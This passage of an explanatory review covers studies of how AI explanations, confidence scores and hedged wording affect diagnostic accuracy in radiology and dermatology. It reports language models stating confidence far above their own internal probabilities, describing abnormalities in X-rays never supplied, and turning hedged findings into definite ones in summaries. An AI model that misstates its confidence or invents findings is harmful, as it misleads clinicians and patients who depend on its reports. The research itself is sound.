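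The combined display did best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. Kayser and colleagues estimate accuracy with text at 76.5% in these cases, and the other figures are calculated from the differences they report.

| Display | Accuracy when explanation and suggestion matched |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 77.3% |
| Heat map | 79.1% |
| Text | 76.5% |
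| Text and heat map | 83.6% |

A poor heat map may be easier to recognise than a poor written explanation. A clinician can see at a glance that the highlighted area is in the wrong place, but has to check a paragraph claim by claim. Consistent with this, participants who correctly rejected a suggestion found heat maps more useful the less correct the maps were, but this was not true of text.

The benefit of the combined display has the strongest support of these results because it remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Some other effects did not, and the evidence for overreliance on text was weaker even before the correction. Also, only six of the 20 X-rays in each set came with wrong suggestions.

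Participants still preferred the text, ranking it highest on average and the heat map lowest. They estimated that the system was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text and 36.0 with the suggestion alone, a difference of about 11 minutes over 100 X-rays.

### Accurate reasons for a wrong diagnosis

The alveolar haemorrhage example shows why checking the facts in an explanation may not be enough. Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), fluid from heart failure and infection can all produce patchy shadows on an X-ray. Suppose the explanation reads "patchy shadows in both lungs, consistent with alveolar haemorrhage", but the patient has heart failure. A doctor who checks the X-ray will find the shadows and may take them as confirmation of haemorrhage. To tell the two conditions apart, she would need to look for a distinguishing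 sign, such as an enlarged heart, which the explanation doesn't mention.

An explanation like this misleads because it leaves out the evidence for the alternative, which an ambiguity explanation would include. Every statement in it could be true, so removing factual errors would not solve the problem.

Kayser and colleagues' study can't show whether explaining the ambiguity would have helped. They excluded X-rays that one radiologist had marked "definitely present" and another "not present", which are the cases that explanations of ambiguity are meant for. Some of the written explanations may have mentioned an alternative diagnosis, as radiologists' reports often do, but the researchers did not compare these with the rest.

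### Marked regions and example images

Other kinds of explanation can also increase agreement with wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that physicians outside radiology were 5.7% more accurate when marks on the X-ray showed where the suggested condition was. But all the advice was right, so the study couldn't test whether the marks also made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

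In a later experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region the advice was based on (a local explanation). The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray (a global explanation).

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
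|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The box was significantly better when the advice was right, and the small difference when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed faster with advice that came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this faster agreement as physicians relying on the advice without checking it.

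The difference between the first two rows is much larger than the difference between the explanations. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice to the same eight X-rays at random, so the advice itself caused the larger difference. One X-ray was normal. In the box group, 66 of the 70 physicians who received right advice called it normal, compared with only six of the 28 who were told it showed pneumonia. Physicians had opened every X-ray before they saw the advice but hadn't recorded a diagnosis, and looking first was evidently not enough to protect them from wrong advice.

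The advice also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers chose at random. Random scores avoid a weakness of the breast ultrasound experiment, where harder images probably got lower scores. The score had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses or on how useful they found the advice. However, higher scores came with more precise boxes and more typical examples, so the effect of the score can't be fully separated from that of the explanation. Every physician saw both a score and an explanation, so the experiment can't show what effect either would have alone.

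### Lay people and physicians judging skin disease

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a larger experiment on text written by language models, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. In it, 623 lay participants decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians had to distinguish between several skin diseases. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with one of several explanations, including heat maps, similar images and text.

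*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that lay participants relied heavily on written explanations. With these explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than with the other displays, and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. The explanations also often made them more confident in their wrong answers.

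Again, average accuracy could hide this harm. Suppose the figures are percentage points and the AI is right 80% of the time. The extra 6.5-point loss on wrong predictions then lowers overall accuracy by 1.3 points. If written explanations raised accuracy on right predictions by 2 points more than the prediction alone did, overall accuracy would still improve, even though people were accepting more of the AI's errors.

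MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found text more convincing when it was vague or generic. Vague text is hard to refute. "Irregular features that may indicate malignancy" could describe a large share of moles, while a specific claim such as "the left border is blurred" could turn out to be false.

The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the lay people did, but accounts of the study differ on how much better. MIT IMES describes them as "not tripped up" by it, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The difference between the groups may also be partly due to their tasks, because a lay person who rejects "melanoma" has only one other answer left, while a physician who rejects one of several diseases still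 has to choose among the rest.

Training also did not fully protect the doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiments. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh* gives one possible reason, which is that the physicians in the dermatology study could compare the text with their own judgment, while lay people may use it to form their first impression. If so, a clinician's experience with the particular disease should matter more than general medical training.

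The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with a text explanation and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that adding text made physicians less accurate. MIT IMES and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* both report that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages.

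Digital Health Insights reports that text explanations also brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, so they had a better sense of when to be cautious. That could lead a physician to refer a patient to a dermatologist when she is unsure of the diagnosis. Measuring only the accuracy of her first diagnosis would miss this benefit.

The prediction-only version may come closest in this study to a plain confidence score. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes it as a prediction with a confidence score. If that description is right, the comparison suggests that explaining the answer adds little accuracy for physicians who already have a score.

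HospiMedica also reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own assessment. It suggests that clinicians should commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output, as the sleep scorers did when they used the AI to check their scoring afterward.

### A list of five diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, comes closer to testing text that covers more than one answer. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of text from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

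The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The gains for the short answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis as their own. For the list, the first item is counted as the AI's diagnosis.

| | AI right, explanation right | AI wrong, explanation right | AI wrong, explanation wrong |
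|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw five possibilities followed the first one when it was wrong far more often than the other groups followed their wrong advice, even though seeing alternatives might be expected to make them question it.

One case shows how a written explanation can persuade clinicians of wrong advice. A 59-year-old woman had four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal areas in the spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

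Metastatic carcinoma was first on the list. The reasons given were that the mass by the eye could have spread from elsewhere and, correctly, that cancer often spreads to the liver, lymph nodes and bones. Lymphoma, sarcoma, sarcoidosis and an inflammatory disease of the eye socket were dismissed, mostly because they would not explain the disease in the rest of the body. A radiologist could check each reason against the scans and find it plausible.

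But the list left out melanoma and the years of blindness, which suggest that the disease began in the eye. The step-by-step text included the blindness and ended with the right diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so readers stop thinking about what might be missing.

This is a warning for ambiguity explanations, although the list was not itself an ambiguity explanation. It included the alternative diagnoses mainly to explain why they were less likely, and it gave evidence for its first choice but none against it.

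The comparison between formats is also less clear than it looks in the table. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the short answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. The percentages for wrong advice therefore come from a few cases, which differed between groups. Some of the wrong diagnoses given with the list may have been more plausible in themselves, whatever the format.

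When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists with the list of alternatives were 95.8% accurate and those with step-by-step reasoning were 94.0% accurate. The researchers point out that this subset leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. The results are good evidence that the step-by-step output as a whole worked better, but weaker evidence that listing alternatives causes overreliance.

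### Reasons for both readings

Two-sided text could reduce overreliance by including the evidence that a one-sided explanation leaves out. For the X-ray that could show pneumonia or heart failure, a one-sided text would mention only the patchy shadow, while a two-sided text would also mention the signs of heart failure. A doctor who found those signs too would have to weigh them against the shadow instead of relying on the shadow alone.

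It could also make her doubt all of the AI's suggestions equally. The figures below are invented. They cover 100 X-rays on which the AI suggests a finding that is either present or absent, and it is right on 70 of them.

| Text | Right suggestions accepted (of 70) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 30) | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 63 | 18 | 75% |
| Two-sided, adds general doubt | 56 | 15 | 71% |
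| Two-sided, helps her spot errors | 61 | 12 | 79% |

Both two-sided texts reduce overreliance, but one lowers the doctor's accuracy and the other raises it. Measuring only how often the doctor accepts wrong advice would make both look like improvements.

The system is most likely to cause general doubt if it argues both sides of every case. A language model asked to argue against an obvious pneumonia will usually do so, and its argument may be as fluent as one an expert would take seriously. The doctor might then order a scan that the patient doesn't need. To avoid this, the system would have to identify ambiguous cases and give a second reading only for those, which brings back the problem of false warnings.

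Even a sound two-sided text takes time to read and leaves the doctor to decide between the two sides. The lists in the radiology study averaged 209 words, more than three times the length of the short answers. A doctor in a hurry may read only the first argument, or choose the one worded more confidently. If the true diagnosis is a third disease, two well-argued alternatives could hide it just as the list of five hid the melanoma.

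None of these experiments compares one-sided with two-sided text. Schaekermann's sleep assistant presented arguments for competing labels, but he compared relevant arguments with random ones. A direct test could reuse most of the design by Kayser and colleagues. Doctors would see the same X-rays and suggestions, with text of equal length that supports either the suggestion alone or both readings. The test would need to include the disputed X-rays that Kayser and colleagues left out, as well as clear ones to measure how often doctors abandon a correct answer after reading the second argument.

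## Uncertainty put into words by doctors and language models

Text that gives two readings of an X-ray also has to convey how well the evidence supports each one. Doctors usually do this with phrases such as "likely pneumonia" or "cannot exclude heart failure", and language models use them too. These phrases are quick to read but contain no number, so the writer and reader may have different probabilities in mind.

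### What the phrases mean

Suppose a radiologist writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" when she thinks the probability is about 5%. The ward doctor, who gives antibiotics whenever the probability is above 15%, takes the phrase to mean about 30%. The patient then gets antibiotics that the ward doctor would not have given at 5%, and neither doctor can discover the misunderstanding from the report.

Some phrases are also easy to confuse with each other. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorted 91 phrases from clinical writing into five levels, with help from a linguist and a clinician.

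| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "ruled out" |
| Probable | "likely", "concerning for" |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "cannot determine" |
| Only being checked for | "rule out", "concern for" |

In this scheme, "pneumonia ruled out" means the patient doesn't have it, while "rule out pneumonia" is a request to check for it. "Concerning for pneumonia" means pneumonia is probable, but "concern for pneumonia" only means someone is looking for it. A busy reader could easily miss either distinction.

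The levels group the phrases but do not assign them probabilities, so "likely" could still mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. Du and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may perceive uncertainty differently but did not measure by how much.

### Radiologists' wording and their agreement

If doctors hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong, a hedge is a useful warning even without a number. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected data that can be used to test whether they do. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries to think aloud as they read chest X-rays and to trace the areas they were looking at. This produced 103,592 spoken readings of 50,312 images.

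The researchers classed a reading as hedged if it used expressions such as "may", "likely" or "cannot exclude". They then compared its findings with the original hospital report. Wording and agreement matched in 54.3% of readings, meaning the radiologist was either confident and agreed with the report or hedged and disagreed. In 23.0% the radiologist was confident but disagreed, and in 22.7% hedged but agreed.

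The paper also gives the total number of hedged readings, which makes it possible to split the 54.3%.

| | Agreed with the report | Disagreed with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| Hedged | 22.7% | 37.9% |

Confident readings agreed with the report 42% of the time and hedged ones 37% of the time, so the hedges would have helped a reader very little in predicting agreement. Even if wording were unrelated to agreement, about 52% of readings would have been either confident and in agreement with the report or hedged and in disagreement with it.

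This doesn't prove that the radiologists hedged badly, because the original report was one radiologist's opinion and a confident reading that contradicted it could have been right. The classification is also crude. Half the readings were longer than 117 words, and a "may" about a minor finding apparently counted the same as doubt about the main diagnosis.

The radiologists sensibly hedged more often on poor images (84.1% of readings) than on good ones (44.2%). But the next doctor can't tell from "possible pneumonia", or from a low confidence score, whether the image was poor or the case was hard.

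Hedging was a poor guide to disagreement between radiologists. For each of four findings, the table compares how often radiologists hedged in their readings with how well they agreed on whether the finding was present. Agreement is measured with a version of kappa for several readers.

| Finding | Readings with hedging | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 78.1% | 0.30 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74.4% | 0.90 |
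| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the centre of the chest) | 49.7% | 0.36 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 47.7% | 0.92 |

Radiologists nearly always agreed on pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and often disagreed on pneumonia, yet they hedged almost as often when reporting effusion as when reporting pneumonia. Some hedges in the effusion readings may have been about other findings in the same patient. But a language model that learns to hedge from texts like these will learn when radiologists use cautious words, which doesn't reliably show which cases they disagree on.

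### A language model's stated confidence

A language model can also state its confidence as a percentage. Researchers can compare this figure with how often the model is right to test its calibration. They can also compare it with the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before picking one, to test whether the stated confidence reflects the model's own calculation.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, made both comparisons with five models and 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first asked the questions normally, then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as the right choice.

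| | Correct, normal questions | Stated confidence, normal questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, answer removed | Model's own probability for its choice, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | Not available |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 91% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% | 28% |
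| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 66% |

On the normal questions, GPT-5's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the other four models were overconfident. Mistral-7B's stated confidence was close to 100%, but half of its answers were wrong. When the correct answer was missing, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 64 percentage points, but its stated confidence fell by only 12.

GPT-4o's stated confidence was close to its own probabilities, so it seems to be a fair account of them, but those probabilities were overconfident. LLaMA-3 stated 97% confidence when its probabilities were spread almost evenly over the four options, which would have badly misinformed a user about the model. The LLaMA-3 result needs caution because some of the paper's figures for that model are inconsistent. For example, its reported rate of confident errors is higher than its overall error rate.

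In the second test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answer from the list, although they present this as a test of missing clinical information. The question still contained all the information needed for the diagnosis, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true. A model that recognised the disease but couldn't find it on the list might reasonably have picked the closest alternative, though not with 97% confidence. Masking evidence in a patient's notes, as the developers of ConfiDx did, is a more realistic test.

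The researchers also added warnings to the normal questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Even the strongest warning lowered average stated confidence by only 1–4 points. The warnings didn't remove any details and the models' accuracy barely changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, although the researchers consider the small drop a failure. The actual problem was that most of the models were already overconfident without the warnings.

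All five models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a model's stated confidence can fail in two separate ways.

A written reason for uncertainty is harder to test than a percentage, but researchers can introduce a cause of uncertainty and check whether the model's output mentions it. Sharma and colleagues did this by degrading chest X-rays. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, mentioned the poor quality of only 20% of blurred images and 12% of low-resolution ones. A model the researchers had trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning and the locations they traced did so for 100% of blurred images and 90% of low-resolution ones. To interpret these rates, a hospital would also need to know how often each model reports poor quality in sharp images.

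The same researchers asked four models to interpret an X-ray without providing one. All four, including the one trained on radiologists' reasoning, reported abnormal findings every time. A model's fluent description of an image is therefore weak evidence that the description is based on an image.

### Hedges lost in rewriting

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise and rewrite notes, so even a well-judged hedge may not reach the clinician who needs it. Du and colleagues tested how many hedges three models keep, using 1,200 clinical documents that contained 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of fracture". The models either summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

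The models dropped many of the conditions. Of those they kept, 34–46% had the same level of certainty as in the original, while 38–45% had become definite statements. For example, "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". Changes towards more doubt were rare, at about 1–2%.

An explicit instruction to preserve hedged statements helped, but the best result was only 62.5%. The gain was larger for summaries than for versions written for patients. The worst result came from Claude Haiku 4.5 when it rewrote documents for patients without this instruction. It kept 33% of the conditions and preserved the certainty of 34% of those, so only about 11 of every 100 original statements kept their original certainty. A good editor might leave out a minor condition but would not change "possible" to "definite".

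One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the correct level for 78% of phrases when the researchers asked it directly. It seems to have understood many of the hedges that it failed to preserve.

The exact percentages are less reliable. About 35% of the statements were plain negations, such as "no pneumonia", so the results cover more than hedges. The researchers found the statements with fixed rules, and two reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct. If the scoring missed paraphrases such as "the doctors aren't sure yet", it would have counted some hedges as lost when they had been kept.

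### Tracing doubt to words in the input

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes ShaQ, a method for identifying which words in a patient's notes caused the uncertainty. A hedge or confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show this. In ShaQ, one language model marks the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers that mean the same thing. ShaQ then calculates the entropy of the grouped answers.

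Suppose a patient reports that his phlegm is "pretty dark" and that he had a fever "yesterday". "Pretty dark" could mean pus or blood, and the fever could have begun yesterday, or he could have only noticed it then. The entropies below are invented.

| Clarified | Remaining entropy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 1.0 bit | – |
| "Pretty dark" only | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| "Yesterday" only | 0.8 bits | 0.2 bits |
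| Both phrases | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits |

The two phrases together account for 0.9 bits, more than the sum of their separate effects. ShaQ divides this total using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly. It averages what each phrase contributes over every order in which someone could clarify them. If *v* is the reduction in entropy, the share of "pretty dark" (phrase 1) is

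$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) + v(1,2) - v(2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.9 - 0.2) = 0.6 .$$

Clarifying "pretty dark" removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty if done first and 0.7 if done second, an average of 0.6. Clarifying "yesterday" removes 0.2 bits if done first and 0.4 if done second, an average of 0.3. The doctor should ask about the phlegm first because "pretty dark" accounts for more of the uncertainty. Neither clarification would remove the remaining 0.1 bit.

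ShaQ can only assign uncertainty to phrases that its first model identifies as ambiguous. It also treats the clarifications as independent. If patients who cough up blood are more likely to have had a fever for days, the method still gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

ShaQ was compared with other methods on two general collections of ambiguous questions. It scored ambiguous questions higher than clear ones in 66% of pairs in the first collection and 78% in the second, while the best alternative in each did so in 61% and 59%. The main paper's medical evidence is two excerpts from simulated interviews. In one, ShaQ marked the phrase "pretty dark", and the doctor's next question was about blood. In the other, it marked a remark about yesterday's fever, and the patient then explained that the fever had lasted several days. The excerpts illustrate the method well, but the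 researchers chose them and did not test whether the marks helped a doctor.

### Marking unsupported words in a summary

A different method looks for doubtful words in a text that someone has already written. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, run a hospital discharge summary through a language model twice, once with the record of the patient's stay and once without it. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, they measure how much the record changes the model's prediction. One such measure is

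$$\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{record, earlier text}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{earlier text}).$$

Suppose the summary tells the patient to keep taking metoprolol, a heart drug. If the record mentions the drug, the model might give that word a probability of 2% without the record and 40% with it. If the record doesn't mention it, the probability might stay at 2%, which suggests that the writer got the drug's name from another source or made a mistake.

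Xiao and colleagues combined hundreds of such signals, including how much attention the model gives to the record. They trained a classifier to detect words that two medical experts had marked as unsupported in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. The table gives the average precision across possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives a score about equal to the share of unsupported tokens. The ranges cover six models.

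| | Unsupported tokens | Best earlier method | Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | 7.3% | 0.09–0.13 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Written by language models | 2.1% | 0.13–0.21 | 0.19–0.31 |

The improvement was much larger for summaries written by doctors (about 3 to 7 times) than for summaries written by language models (1.1 to 2.1 times). Hospitals checking automatically written summaries would therefore get the weaker performance. The comparison also favours Reverse Probing because it learned from the experts' marks and the earlier methods did not.

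The paper distinguishes uncertainty from factual error, but it trains and tests its method on unsupported facts. A mark therefore means a word resembles those experts found unsupported, not that the writer was unsure of it. If a summary accurately repeats "possible pneumonia" from the record, the words are well supported even though the diagnosis is still in doubt.

### One score or many marks

More detailed marking of uncertainty seems likely to help people find the doubtful part of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 US adults, nearly all with a university degree. They excluded anyone with a medical occupation, so none of the participants were clinicians.

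Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model's answer, which was right for four and wrong for four. They could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with one uncertainty score;
- the answer with a diagram of the arguments for and against its main claim, with a score for each;
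- the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

| | Answer alone | One score | Scored arguments | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shaded words significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 82.7% to 88.6% when it was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Participants may have taken the unshaded words as confirmation. The single score and the scored arguments lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. No display significantly changed accuracy.

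The scored arguments also reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the answer alone, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives much lower figures for the same group. But participants also reported relying more on the AI, which supports the finding that they checked less.

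This is a reason for caution about ambiguity explanations, because a diagram with arguments on both sides is the most similar to them of these displays. People may feel they have checked an answer after reading the case against it, even though the same model wrote both sides.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked very different and measured uncertainty in different ways. The single score and the argument scores came from prompting the model to rate its uncertainty, while the shading came from the probability of each word. A word's probability can be low because a synonym would also fit, as with "doctor" and "physician", even when the model is not uncertain about the medicine. The researchers also deliberately used scores that could be overconfident, as scores in current systems often are. Better scores might have improved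 accuracy.

Clinicians might respond differently because they can compare an argument with what they already know. They also have less time to follow links, so a display that discourages checking could affect them more. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

### Making a written explanation checkable

For the X-ray that could show pneumonia or heart failure, a language model might write "findings may represent pneumonia, clinical correlation advised". A clinician can't check this sentence, because it is compatible with almost any outcome. A more useful explanation would be: "The patchy shadow low in the right lung supports pneumonia. The enlarged heart and the fluid at the base of both lungs support heart failure. About 12 in 20 radiologists would choose pneumonia."

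This version points to findings that the clinician can look for on the X-ray. Developers can also test whether the model depends on those findings by covering part of the image. Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region that showed a disease. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4% for their own model. To test an explanation of doubt, developers could cover the heart and see whether the model's argument for heart failure weakens.

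A model that names the right location could still fail such a test. Training on locations that radiologists had traced made the model better at describing where findings were, but heat maps of its internal processing did not move closer to the radiologists' traces. Heat maps are imperfect evidence, but the model may have learned to write the correct location without relying on that part of the image.

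Because fluent one-sided text can persuade clinicians of a wrong diagnosis, the explanation also gives the evidence for both readings.

Developers can test the last sentence, "about 12 in 20", by collecting the cases for which the system gives this estimate, showing them to a panel of radiologists and counting the votes. Sharma and colleagues took a step in this direction by training a model to predict from the image how much readers would disagree about each finding. However, the images with more than one reading had only about two on average, which is enough to detect a disagreement but not to tell a 12-to-8 split from a 19-to-1 split.

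A hospital that prefers familiar phrases could test them in a similar way. It could define "likely" as 60–80%, print the range next to the word, and later check how often diagnoses labelled "likely" were right. Software that summarises the report would need to copy both the phrase and the range, so that "likely pneumonia (60–80%)" does not become "pneumonia" in the discharge letter.
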